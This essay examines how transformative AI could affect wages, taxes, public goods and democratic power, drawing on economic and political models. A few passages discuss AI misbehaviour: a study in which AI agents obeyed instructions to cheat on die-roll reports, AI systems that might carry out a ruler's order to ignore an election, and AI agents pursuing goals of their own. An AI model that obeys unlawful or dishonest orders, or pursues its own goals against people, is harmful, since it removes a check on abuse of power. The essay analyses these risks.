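### Efficient markets in which people starve

People can starve even when markets are efficient. The London Review of Books' *Poverty and Famines*, a review of the economist Amartya Sen's book of that name, explains his view that starvation depends on whether people can get food, whatever the total supply. A man who buys his bread by selling umbrellas can starve beside a full bakery if nobody wants his umbrellas any more. Sen estimated that Bengal had only about 5 per cent less food in 1943 than its average over the previous five years, yet around three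 million people died. Some historians dispute his harvest figures. The victims included many landless labourers, fishers and craftsmen, whose earnings no longer bought enough rice.

Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that everyone could survive without trading. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, drop that assumption and show that the welfare theorems still hold, with some technical changes, in an economy where people starve. They conclude that such deaths are not a market failure in any normal sense, and that this makes laissez-faire much less acceptable.

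A village of 100 people and 100 hectares can illustrate their main example, a farming economy. Each hectare yields a tonne of grain and takes one person half a year to farm, and a person needs half a tonne a year to live. The harvest is 100 tonnes, twice what the village needs, but it requires only 50 full-time workers. Forty villagers own all the land and work on it themselves, so the other 60 compete for ten jobs, which pushes the wage down to the half tonne a worker needs to live. The ten who are hired survive and the other 50 starve, while the landowners keep 95 tonnes. The result is Pareto efficient because feeding the 50 would leave the landowners with less.

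Coles and Hammond show that giving the poor land or money can save everyone whenever there is enough food, but subsidising food saves no one. In the village, cheaper grain would still leave only ten jobs, and competition would push wages down until they again bought half a tonne. Taking 30 tonnes from the landowners would feed all 60 landless villagers and still leave each landowner 1.75 tonnes on average.

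AI could put most people in the position of the landless villagers, depending on how much their work could still earn.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. His argument relies on comparative advantage, which means being better at one task relative to the other tasks one could do. In his example, an AI system can create $1,000 of value in a doctor's appointment, compared with $200 for a human doctor, but the same computing power could create $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. The AI should therefore do the engineering while the human sees the patient, and together they create $2,200.

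This works because computing power is scarce. With twice as much of it, AI could do the engineering and see the patient too, and the doctor would have to find other work that no AI was free to do. She can always find some, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee what it will pay.

Suppose that in the job where people do best compared with AI, an hour of human work produces 1 per cent as much as an hour of AI work. An employer will then pay a person at most 1 per cent of what an hour of AI work costs. If computing power is so scarce that an hour of AI work costs $1,000, the person can earn up to $10 an hour. If companies build enough computing power to bring that price down to $5, the most the person can earn falls to five cents an hour.

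Smith expects demand to prevent this. He argues that more AI makes society richer and willing to pay more for AI's best uses, so the opportunity cost of using AI elsewhere keeps rising. But a wage depends on the least valuable job that AI still does, since that is the job a person could take over. Total spending on AI can rise while the price of another AI-hour falls, just as a city values its water highly but pays very little for one more litre. If companies compete to supply AI-hours that cost them $5 each, the price won't stay at $1,000.

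Even a wage of five cents an hour may not mean poverty if other prices fall too. Suppose an AI-hour produces 100 shirts. When it rents for $1,000, a shirt costs $10, and a person who makes one shirt an hour earns enough to buy one. When it rents for $5, a shirt costs five cents, and she can still buy one with an hour's pay. But she becomes poorer if the other things she needs don't get cheaper. If food and rent stay at $200 a week, she earns $400 for 40 hours at the old wage but only $2 at the new one.

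She may not find work even at five cents an hour. Goldstein and Salib note that communicating with people could become too costly for far more intelligent AI systems. If explaining a job and checking the results costs 20 cents an hour, nobody will hire someone whose work is worth five cents. A minimum wage would also rule out the job, but abolishing the minimum wage would gain her only $2 a week.

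### Competition for land and energy

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still fell sharply after motor vehicles arrived. Smith argues that this happened because horses needed city land for stables and people's time for their care, and both became more profitable in other uses. People and AI likewise compete for energy. AI's owners could bid up energy prices until other people could not afford electricity or even food.

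Suppose a hectare can feed ten people or, covered in solar panels, earn an AI company $50,000 a year. The ten people must then pay $5,000 each just to use the land. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year can pay this if they earn $10 an hour, or $20,000 a year, but not if they earn five cents an hour, or $100 a year. Markets have sent resources to distant buyers before. Smith cites the famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, which some historians think growing cash crops made worse.

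He still finds a shortage of computing power more likely than a shortage of energy. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, which suggests that chip production has its own bottlenecks. If so, chips would remain expensive and people could keep their well-paid jobs. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this optimistic conclusion reverses if the bottleneck is instead something people need to live.

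When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added that his argument supports some limit on data centres, so that they never use too much of the land and energy people need. His optimistic case about jobs therefore includes a regulation that many advocates of minimal regulation would oppose. A land tax could serve the same purpose without singling out AI, as long as the revenue went to people who would otherwise be priced out.

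### Work that customers want people to do

Some customers will pay for a human even when a machine does the job better. People watch human footballers and may prefer a human nurse. Goldstein and Salib suggest this preference could grow as people get richer.

Even a little of this spending could replace a lot of lost wages. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and workers receive $60 billion of it. If AI made the economy ten times larger, spending 6 per cent of the new total on human-made services would pay workers the same $60 billion. But workers might not share it equally. For example, a few musicians could earn most of what people spend on music. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, a reply to the optimistic case, observes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. No economic law ensures that there will be enough of these jobs for everyone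 who wants one.

Other jobs may survive because they complement AI. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of a radiologist. AI can read the scans, but the radiologist still talks to patients, works with other doctors and decides whether an abnormality needs treatment. Cheaper scans could mean more patients and higher pay for whoever makes those decisions. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* doubts that most workers have knowledge or judgement of this kind. Companies can also earn more by automating a radiologist's remaining tasks as those tasks become more valuable.

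Dean Ball is worried too, although he is sceptical of most AI regulation. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said the balance between labour and capital that underpins liberal societies might collapse. He feared most people would be left with work such as home care, religious practice and sex work.

### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the move to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do all human work. They divide work into tasks that need different amounts of computing power. As computing power grows, machines take over increasingly hard tasks. This pushes workers out of some jobs, but investment in machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

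A simplified version shows both effects. Let a be the share of tasks machines can do and k the number of machines per worker. A machine does as much as a worker in the tasks it can do, and each task takes an equal share of total spending. As long as workers earn at least as much as machines, their wage is

*(k × (1 − a) / a)^a*

where a wage of 1 is what a worker would produce without machines.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
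|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 10 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 13.9 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

As automation spreads, wages rise at first because machines take over some of the work and people concentrate on the rest, then fall because too many people compete for the few tasks left. More machines raise wages as long as people are needed for some tasks. If automation goes from 50 to 90 per cent while the number of machines per worker grows from 10 to 100, the wage rises from 3.2 to 8.7. Once machines can do everything, workers and machines are interchangeable, and extra machines no longer raise the wage.

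Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep rising in the long run if there are enough very difficult tasks for investment to keep up with automation. If there are too few, automation outpaces investment and wages collapse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a scenario in which wages grow at first but collapse before machines can do every task, after which labour and computing power earn equal returns. In the table's first column, the wage is back to 1 when machines can do only 91 per cent of tasks, because there are then enough machines to compete with people for work. A more aggressive scenario reaches full automation within five years.

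Smith thinks the model supports his view that people will never become obsolete, because wages in it fall a long way but not to zero. The model assumes that a person does as much work as one unit of computing power. If a unit did a hundred times as much as a person, the wage after the collapse would be a hundredth of what a unit earned. Smith also reports that, in the model, scarce land and energy can push wages down further and new inventions can push them up. He therefore agrees with Korinek and Suh that comparative advantage will leave people something to do. Whether people can live on what they earn depends on how cheap computing power becomes and whether its owners need the same land and energy that people do.

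### What labour-market data show

In August 2026, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers by AI, but found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The first version of this research, published in 2025, used records from the payroll company ADP to compare workers within the same firms. This rules out the explanation that exposed workers happened to work for struggling companies, but not every other cause, such as companies having hired too many young programmers during the pandemic.

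Comparing employment in two groups can also exaggerate job losses. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from exposed jobs to the others. Exposed jobs now employ 90 young people and the others 110, a gap of 18 per cent, though everyone still has a job. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites a 2025 version of the study as showing that unemployment rose by 16 per cent in exposed junior roles, but the study measured a relative fall in employment.

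Even perfect data on today's jobs could not show what will happen to wages if AI can do nearly all work. In the second column of the table, wages are higher when machines can do 70 per cent of tasks than when they can do half, but then they fall. An economist who saw wages rise until machines could do 70 per cent of tasks could not tell whether they would keep rising or collapse, because that depends on the tasks machines cannot yet do.

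Two historical examples have the same limitation, because people were still needed for many tasks. According to Smith, the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite decades of automation. Irwin and colleagues point instead to Britain between 1790 and 1830, when output per worker grew quickly but real wages stagnated. Still, the British example shows that wages can take most of a working life to recover.

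### Taxes and transfers

A government could protect wages directly by reserving some jobs for people. Ball expects teachers, therapists and screenwriters to demand such rules. The rules would help people who already had a protected job but hurt customers and anyone who lost a different job. Taxing the gains from AI and paying everyone a basic income would help all three groups, so most liberals should prefer it.

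The share of output needed to fund a basic income depends on how much AI enlarges the economy. Paying everyone half of today's average income would take half of today's output, but only 5 per cent of the output of an economy ten times larger. The payment would have to rise with the price of food and housing, since land could get more expensive while most other things got cheaper.

Economists usually worry that transfers discourage work. That matters less when an hour's work is worth five cents, because society loses little if someone stays at home. The harder problem is to find something to tax. Irwin and colleagues use a model by Korinek and Lockwood in which taxes on labour can raise at most

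*(1 − α) / (1 + ε × (1 − α))*

of national income, where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly people avoid the tax by working less. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46 per cent when workers receive 60 per cent of income, but below 10 per cent when they receive 10 per cent.

Taxing capital would reach the people who gained, but it could hurt workers if it came too early. When machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, cutting the number of machines per worker from 100 to 50 lowers the wage in the table from 8.7 to 4.7. When machines can do everything, the wage stays at 1 however few machines there are. A heavy tax on investment therefore harms workers much less after full automation than before it. A tax on land does not have this problem, because it does not reduce the amount of land.

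Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the tokens of text that AI companies sell. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company would owe ten cents on a service it sold for $1. Cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens, so developers could not easily under-report it. Each country would tax the AI its residents used, which would give poorer countries some revenue even if they had no AI companies. Models that people run on their own computers would be harder to tax, which Irwin and colleagues treat as an unsolved problem.

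One proposal is to tax AI tokens only when final consumers use them, to avoid discouraging companies from investing in AI. A household would pay tax on its AI tutor, but a shoe factory that replaced its whole staff with AI would pay nothing on the tokens it used. The tax would therefore miss much of the automation that threatens wages. A general sales tax would cover the shoes as well as the tutor, and it would not need any law specific to AI.

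### Owning shares in AI

People could insure themselves against losing their wages to AI by buying shares in the companies that gain from it. To replace a salary of $50,000 at a return of 5 per cent, a worker needs $1 million. If AI shares rise tenfold as her wages disappear, she needs to buy only $100,000 worth beforehand. But many workers don't have $100,000, and those with the least savings need the insurance most. Share prices may already reflect the expected success of AI, in which case they would rise less and she would need to buy more.

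A government could buy shares for everyone through a public fund. It could then pay citizens a yearly dividend, as Alaska does from its oil fund, or give them the shares themselves. Letting people sell their shares would give them more freedom, but some would sell cheaply when they needed cash, as many Russians did with their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s. Banning sales would prevent this, but libertarians would object to overriding people's own judgement.

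Goldstein and Salib argue that taxes and ownership affect each other. If the state redistributes enough money, ordinary people can buy AI systems and shares with it, so ownership spreads without a separate programme. This works only if people receive more than they need to live on, because a family that spends its whole payment on food and rent has nothing left to invest.

A follower of Nozick could accept a guaranteed minimum paid for by the owners of land and energy, but would reject most of these schemes as taking justly held property. Classical liberals can more easily support them, because a broad tax on land or consumption would interfere less with how companies use AI than rules about which jobs AI may do.

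### If capital outweighs everything else

Some critics argue that a basic income would not solve a deeper problem, the loss of social mobility. Today a talented person with little money can beat a rich person with a bad idea, because talent is rare and often hard to buy. If anyone with enough computing power could run a million copies of the best AI engineer, money would buy results directly. Poor people would lose their main way of becoming rich or influential, and whoever owned the most capital when AI arrived might stay ahead permanently.

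Goldstein and Salib reply that "voters do not want to starve". If AI displaced most workers, most of the electorate would demand redistribution, rather than just a small, poor minority, and a majority can tax even one company that owns all the AI. Redistribution would also keep ordinary people important as customers, so businesses would still make what those people wanted.

This is a good answer to the fear of mass destitution in a democracy, provided the state keeps responding to its voters, but it is less convincing as an answer to the fear of a fixed hierarchy. Someone with a comfortable basic income might still have no way to rise, since the wages that once let poor people catch up would be gone. If two people invest $10,000 and $1 million at the same return, the second will remain a hundred times richer.

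Taxes can also prevent a fixed hierarchy. Suppose everyone saves at the same rate and earns the same return, and the state takes 2 per cent of all wealth each year and shares it equally. The gap between each person's wealth and the average, as a percentage of the average, would then halve about every 35 years. The rich usually save more, so in practice the gaps would shrink more slowly or the tax rate would have to be higher. Voters who are comfortable may not demand such a tax.

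The reply also leaves out people in other countries. An accountant in Nairobi can lose her job to an American AI company, but she cannot vote for the politicians who tax it. Kenya could tax the AI services its residents buy, as Irwin and colleagues suggest, but it would collect little from people who had lost their incomes. Voters in the United States could be fully protected from destitution and still have no self-interested reason to protect her.

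## Public goods and political power when the state needs its citizens less

Taxes, transfers, antitrust law and research grants can correct many market failures, but only if a government wants to use them. Elections give governments one reason to do so, and their need for people to work, pay taxes and fight gives them another. Transformative AI could end that need even if constitutions stay the same.

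### Taxes, soldiers and schools

Kulveit and colleagues think this need explains much of why states treat people well. A state that wanted a productive economy and a motivated army had to educate its people, and it often gave them political rights as well. They believe the same pressures helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, so he can't treat their families too badly, and he has to worry that they will refuse an order to shoot.

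AI could weaken all these constraints. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could replace many police officers and soldiers. Governments would have ordinary reasons to make these changes, since AI administrators work quickly and cheaply, and a country that keeps human soldiers may fear a neighbour that doesn't. In 2025 Albania's prime minister named an AI system minister for public procurement, saying it would end corruption in tenders. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones. Citizens would then find it harder to understand or contest decisions.

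Kulveit and colleagues argue that a failing part of society can influence the healthy parts that might otherwise correct it. States can regulate harmful industries, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape public policy and popular culture. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If the state replaces people's lost wages with a monthly payment, it solves an economic problem, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it, and officials can threaten to stop the payment.

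Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar danger "the intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have bad governments. They fear that once AI supplies what states and companies need, both will lose their reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine want stronger democratic institutions but don't expect these alone to hold if powerful people no longer need anyone else.

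### Why leaders supply public goods

Goldstein and Salib are more confident in elections, partly because of selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2003) set out in *The Logic of Political Survival*. The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the people whose support the leader needs to stay. The winning coalition is about half the voters in a democracy, but it may be a few generals and party officials in an autocracy.

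Suppose a leader has $100 billion to spend. She can divide it among her supporters or spend it all on a public good, such as clean air, that is worth $5,000 to every citizen.

| What each supporter gets | Coalition of 1,000 | Coalition of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Private payments | $100 million | $2,000 |
| The public good | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Handing out money and providing the public good are equally good for the leader when her coalition has 20 million members. She does far better to hand out money if the coalition has only 1,000 members, but the public good wins her more support if it has 50 million, and everyone outside the coalition enjoys it too.

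The size of the selectorate also affects how loyal supporters are. Suppose an autocrat needs 1,000 supporters and can pick them from 100 million people. A challenger may offer one supporter $100 million to switch sides, but can replace him with anyone once in power. If the supporter's chance of keeping his place is 1 in 100,000, the offer is worth $1,000 on average. The autocrat can therefore keep his supporters cheaply and spend the rest on himself. In a democracy, a voter who switches sides has about an even chance of being in the next winning coalition, so the leader has to work harder to keep her support.

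Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why AI would change these incentives. The theory doesn't require voters to have jobs. If the coalition stays large, a leader still has to please it, whether her revenue comes from wages or from AI.

### Buying votes with persuasion

Public goods are the best way to please a large coalition only if nothing cheaper works, and AI persuasion may be cheaper. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

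Suppose each conversation with an AI canvasser costs $1, and one in 20 changes a vote. For $50 million, a leader could reach 50 million people and gain 2.5 million votes, enough to decide a close election. The public good in the table costs 2,000 times as much as this campaign.

The one-in-20 figure is only an assumption, and people may become harder to persuade after many such conversations. Opposition parties would also use AI, and if their systems were equally good, the effects might largely cancel out. Voters would then judge the leader by her schools and hospitals again. The greater danger is that one party has much better AI than the others, or that the company behind the most widely used assistant takes sides. In either case, the leader would still need 50 million votes but would have less reason to earn them with public goods.

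### Moral public goods

Some public goods matter to people because of their values. Suppose each of a million citizens would like to see less poverty abroad, and values every dollar spent on reducing it at a thousandth of a cent. None of them would donate voluntarily, because a donor would get only a thousandth of a cent's worth of satisfaction from each dollar given. But a tax of $100 per person would raise $100 million, which each citizen would value at $1,000, so they would all vote for it.

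Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor (2026) call these moral public goods. According to Goldstein and Salib, they argue in *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* that such goods will matter more in the future than they do now. One reason to agree is that people who already have most of what they want for themselves may care more about other things. Davidson and colleagues count democratic government as one way to supply these goods, but warn of difficulties when voters value different ones. If half the citizens care about poverty and the other half about wilderness, each dollar spent on either has half as many supporters as it would if they all cared about the same cause.

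Goldstein and Salib answer that leaders of large coalitions have their own reason to supply public goods. That reason is weaker for moral public goods, because those who benefit may be foreigners, animals or future generations, who are not in the coalition. A leader will help them only as much as her supporters want.

The number of people whose values count also matters. Suppose only 1,000 of the million citizens had any influence. They could still tax everyone $100, raising $100 million. Sharing this among themselves would give them $100,000 each, while spending it on poverty abroad would be worth only $1,000 to each of them. A small elite might happen to be generous, but its members would have to care more than 100 times as much to prefer spending the money on the poor.

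### Oil states and Norway

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which fund themselves from sources such as oil revenue, as evidence of what happens when a state doesn't need its people's taxes. The rulers of such a state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and people who pay no tax have less reason to demand a say in how the state spends its money.

Irwin and colleagues name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claim that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are well off by world standards. Those two countries are better evidence of a different danger, that a state can provide for its citizens for decades without letting them choose who governs.

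Goldstein and Salib argue that critics have misread the economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work on Arab oil states made the idea famous. Beblawi's theory covers states that live mainly on external rents, meaning income from abroad that the domestic economy did not produce. He says even a large internal rent does not qualify. The theory also requires that only a small part of the population be involved in collecting the rent, as in a Gulf state that owns its oil and needs few citizens to pump and sell it.

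Goldstein and Salib think a state that taxed privately owned AI would still need its citizens' cooperation. The citizens would own the AI systems, and they could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike. Goldstein and Salib give the example of Norway, where the state largely controls the country's great resource wealth but still answers to voters and relies on private companies to help extract the oil.

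Beblawi's definition may fit AI better than Goldstein and Salib suggest. A country whose AI companies sell mostly to foreigners would receive much of its income from abroad, and a few thousand people might be able to run its data centres. The country would not be a rentier state in Beblawi's full sense if the companies were private and had earned the money by building something useful. But critics worry that its government would need few of its citizens, and this would still be true.

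The owners' power to withhold taxes protects other people only if there are many owners. Suppose a state raises $1 trillion a year by taxing 100 million workers $10,000 each. If a million of them refuse to pay, it loses 1 per cent of its revenue. If it raises the same sum equally from five AI companies, a single refusal costs it 20 per cent. The state then has to listen to the five companies and can ignore everyone else. The redistribution that Goldstein and Salib expect could turn more people into owners if it started early, but a government that already ignored most of its citizens would have no reason to start redistributing wealth to them.

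A capital strike is also easier to break than a labour strike. A government can seize a data centre and keep it running, but it can't use a surgeon's skill without her cooperation. Goldstein and Salib say that a democracy could easily expropriate a company that owned all the AI. If so, a ruler who ignores the voters could do it too, and the owners' threat to stop production would not restrain him much.

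Norway was already a stable democracy when companies struck oil there in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that resource wealth doesn't destroy good institutions that are already in place. Its example is less reassuring about AI, because most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, and the state still needs them as nurses, engineers and soldiers.

### Democracy as a promise to share

Goldstein and Salib also rely on a theory of why the rich gave the poor the vote. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) starts from a society in which the rich decide how much to share and the poor can sometimes threaten a revolution.

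Suppose a revolution would destroy a lot of wealth but leave the poor with 20 a year. The rich would rather pay them 30 a year than lose everything. But the poor can organise a revolution in only one year out of ten, and they expect the rich to pay only in those years. A promise of 30 a year is then worth only about 3 a year on average, so the poor revolt when they get the chance. The rich can make their promise believable by extending the vote, which lets the poor set the payment themselves every year, including the nine years when they couldn't revolt. The poor then expect 30 a year and have no reason to revolt.

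An early case of automation provides some evidence for this. In the Swing riots of 1830, English farm labourers smashed threshing machines and burned barns. Caprettini and Voth (2020), cited by Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) in *Automation and Repression*, link the riots to the spread of those machines. Aidt and Franck (2015) found in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* that candidates who favoured extending the vote did better in the 1831 election in places close to the riots. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year, but the Act gave the vote mainly to the middle class, not to the labourers.

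In this theory, the rich would have no reason to extend the vote if AI made revolution impossible. Goldstein and Salib are not sure that it will. AI could help the state detect plots, but it could also put powerful weapons in the hands of ordinary people, so leaders might have more to fear. Relying on that fear is uncomfortable, because a government that feared mass-casualty attacks by its own citizens would have a strong excuse to watch all of them. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AI agents with their own goals might come into conflict with leaders and demand a share of the wealth. But such agents would be bargaining for themselves, and people would benefit only if their interests coincided with the agents' interests.

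Goldstein and Salib point out that in countries where people already have the vote, taking it away requires either broad consent or a coup.

### Acemoglu on automation and coups

Daron Acemoglu, whose earlier work supports Goldstein and Salib's case, has since reached a much darker conclusion. Acemoglu and colleagues combine a model of automation with a model of revolt. Companies decide which tasks to give to machines. Each worker then decides whether to join a revolt, which succeeds only if enough others join. If neither side does anything else, the chance that the existing order survives is

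*labour's share of income / (β × capital's share of income)*

where β measures how much a successful revolt offers the people who take part. If β is 3 and labour's share is 60 per cent, the chance of survival is 50 per cent. It falls to 22 per cent when labour's share is 40 per cent, and to 8 per cent when it is 20 per cent.

This creates a market failure among the owners of capital. A company that replaces its workers makes a revolt slightly more likely, which endangers every other company's property, but it has no reason to take that danger into account. Companies therefore automate more than the owners as a group would want. In this model, a fall in wages raises the risk of revolt as well as moving money between buyers and sellers, unlike in the textbook case of the accountant and her cheaper competitor.

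A state run for the owners could slow automation, share the proceeds with workers or repress them. Sharing costs more as automation advances, because it takes larger transfers to keep workers from revolting. Repression takes a constant share of output in the model, since an army costs much the same whether labour earns half the national income or a tenth. The owners therefore tend to switch to repression as machines accumulate. They keep sharing if repression is very expensive or if the threat of revolt is so weak that small payments can prevent it.

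Acemoglu and colleagues then suppose that the country begins as a democracy, in which voters choose the highest tax rate they can enforce. When there is a great deal of capital, the owners gain from a coup if that tax rate is higher than

*1 − (1 − χ) × (1 − R)*

where R is the share of output that repression costs and χ is the chance that a revolt succeeds anyway. One of the paper's illustrations sets R at 65 per cent and χ at 5 per cent. With those figures, owners would gain from a coup only if the tax rate exceeded about 67 per cent. If AI surveillance cut the cost of repression to 30 per cent of output, they would gain at any rate above about 34 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI may well make repression cheaper, though they leave this out of their main model.

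This result counts against expecting heavy taxes on AI to protect the public, because in the model heavy taxes make a coup worthwhile. But the model assumes that owners can organise a coup whenever they would gain from one, and that workers own nothing while capitalists own everything. If most voters had substantial shares in AI companies, far fewer people would gain from ending democracy. This supports Goldstein and Salib's view that broad ownership matters, and it is a reason to spread ownership before wages fall.

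History is also more varied than the model's long-run prediction. Acemoglu and colleagues say that the Mexican state used force when miners feared that machines would replace them. American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners, and Brazil mixed force with redistribution during the land protests of the 1990s. These cases don't show what would happen to people nobody needed. The American miners could bargain because the United States wanted coal for the winter in 1902 and for the war in 1943.

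Owners may not need a coup. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that lobbying and campaign contributions could reduce redistribution to voters enough for owners to tolerate democracy, in which case elections would continue.

### Who enforces an election result

Selectorate theory takes the rules for choosing a leader as given. If the law requires a leader to win 50 million votes, her winning coalition has 50 million members. Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, ask what makes her obey that law after she loses.

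At present, part of the answer is that to stay in office she needs officials to carry out her orders, and police and soldiers to remove the people who object. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government replaced him and sent the army in. Still, a ruler has to find enough people who will obey, and she can't be sure of them in advance.

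AI could greatly reduce the number of people a leader needs to stay in power. Suppose her plan to ignore an election depends on 500 officers, each of whom independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The plan has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret. If it depends on only five people who control automated police and weapons, and each is equally likely to expose it, the chance of it staying secret is about 95 per cent. Those five people could be enough to keep her in power even if she didn't win the 50 million votes the constitution still required.

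Whether AI systems would obey such orders depends on how developers train them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) had people tell an agent how to report die rolls, where higher reported numbers earned more money. When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, AI models were far more likely to comply than human agents. Guardrails reduced this obedience but usually didn't eliminate it. Lying about a die roll is very different from firing on a crowd, and newer models may behave differently. Developers could also train a military AI to refuse unlawful orders more reliably than a frightened conscript would. But whoever controls its training could remove that refusal from every copy at once, which no government can do with human soldiers.

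Goldstein and Salib point out that liberal democracies prevent anyone from becoming dominant by dividing power among courts, legislatures and regions and by holding regular elections. They doubt that people used to such a system would agree to give one institution overwhelming power. This is a good reply to the fear that voters would deliberately hand such power to a world government. It is less convincing against a president who already commands the police and quietly replaces them, because courts and legislatures rely on other people to enforce their decisions.

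The argument therefore holds if control of force stays divided while AI takes over human work. If that control becomes concentrated, a large electorate gives a leader no reason to supply public goods, because she can lose an election and still stay in office.

### Pensioners and peers

Pensioners may be the best evidence that people can keep political influence without economic power. Few of them work and none are likely to fight, yet rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them because pensioners vote in large numbers. If governments treated people well only because they needed their labour, they would have cut pensions long ago.

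But pensioners live among workers whom the state does need. Those workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that abolished elections to save money on pensions would face opposition from both groups. No democracy has yet had an electorate in which the state needed hardly anyone's work.

The British aristocracy lost its economic lead long before it lost its political power. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that English landowners lost out to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. Yet the House of Lords could still block any law in 1909, when it rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The government then threatened to create hundreds of new peers to outvote the old ones, and in 1911 the Lords gave up its veto.

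The aristocrats kept their lives, their votes and much of their property, which supports the hope that a group can lose its dominance peacefully. But their veto survived mostly because they rarely used it on anything that mattered greatly to the people who had overtaken them. When they did use it that way, they lost it within two years. A legal right to vote on how to share the proceeds of AI would be a bigger obstacle to the owners of AI than the Lords was to the industrialists.

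### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises stories of gradual decline for leaving out the people who would fight back. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the decline but not feedback that could slow it. He also thinks they treat technology as the main cause of events and give too little weight to organised groups and conflict.

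Jedlička stresses that people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may strike, vote for a ban or attack data centres years before most jobs disappear. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that expectations of very powerful AI could cause before such AI exists.

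Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues pay little attention to organised resistance, and a smooth slide into powerlessness seems unlikely in a country with unions, parties and a free press. But resistance may fail. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the threat of revolt drives owners towards repression, and Jedlička expects only that events may branch, reverse or change suddenly. His argument makes gradual disempowerment harder to predict and suggests that resistance has to come early, while companies still need workers.

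*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different criticism, about who would lose power. It accepts that states could stop caring about citizens whose work has no value, and that power could pass to a few owners, executives and officials. But it finds little reason to think that those people would lose power too, unless AI systems pursued goals of their own. This matters a great deal for whether humanity as a whole loses control, but less for a liberal defence of markets, since Pettit and Rawls would already reject a society ruled by a few hundred people, and Mill would hardly call it free.

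Drago and Laine want to act while people still have bargaining power. Their plan has three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratise. They would fund defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, so that a disaster doesn't give governments a reason to take control of AI. They would build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and let small businesses adapt AI models to their local knowledge. They would also bring political institutions closer to the people they serve.

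Much of this suits supporters of minimal regulation, because it relies more on new technology and wide ownership than on restricting developers. But companies may not choose tools that keep people employed once full automation is cheaper. Drago and Laine accept that human workers will eventually become uncompetitive, and hope that ownership of AI will have spread widely by then.

They may have less time than they thought. They estimated that AI would take almost seven years to manage month-long software tasks with 80 per cent reliability. The length of task AI could do was then doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, puts the more recent doubling time at just over four months. At that pace, the same progress would take about four years, roughly one election cycle in many democracies.

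Some of the most useful protections would not restrict AI developers. A legislature could require a human officer to approve any use of force by an automated system, divide control of such systems among several agencies, and let courts inspect the systems' instructions. These rules would bind the police and the army, which even libertarians want the law to restrain. They would be easiest to pass while the government still needed human officers, who could refuse orders to break them.

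## AI systems as owners, contractors and voters

People can live on dividends, or on taxes that a state collects from AI companies, only while the AI systems running the economy respect property, contracts and tax law. If those systems have their own goals and become much more economically powerful than people, people need a reason to expect them to obey the law. One liberal answer is to give AI systems rights, so that they have something to lose by breaking it.

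### Why AI systems might pay their taxes

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel compares AI systems to working taxpayers and humans to pensioners. By his estimate, Americans who earn over $100,000 give up about a fifth of their income to support the old. Few would volunteer that much for a 70-year-old stranger, but they pay because emigrating or becoming an outlaw would be worse for them. They might leave if the tax rate were 99 per cent or if the law forbade them to work, so Patel warns against treating AI systems that way.

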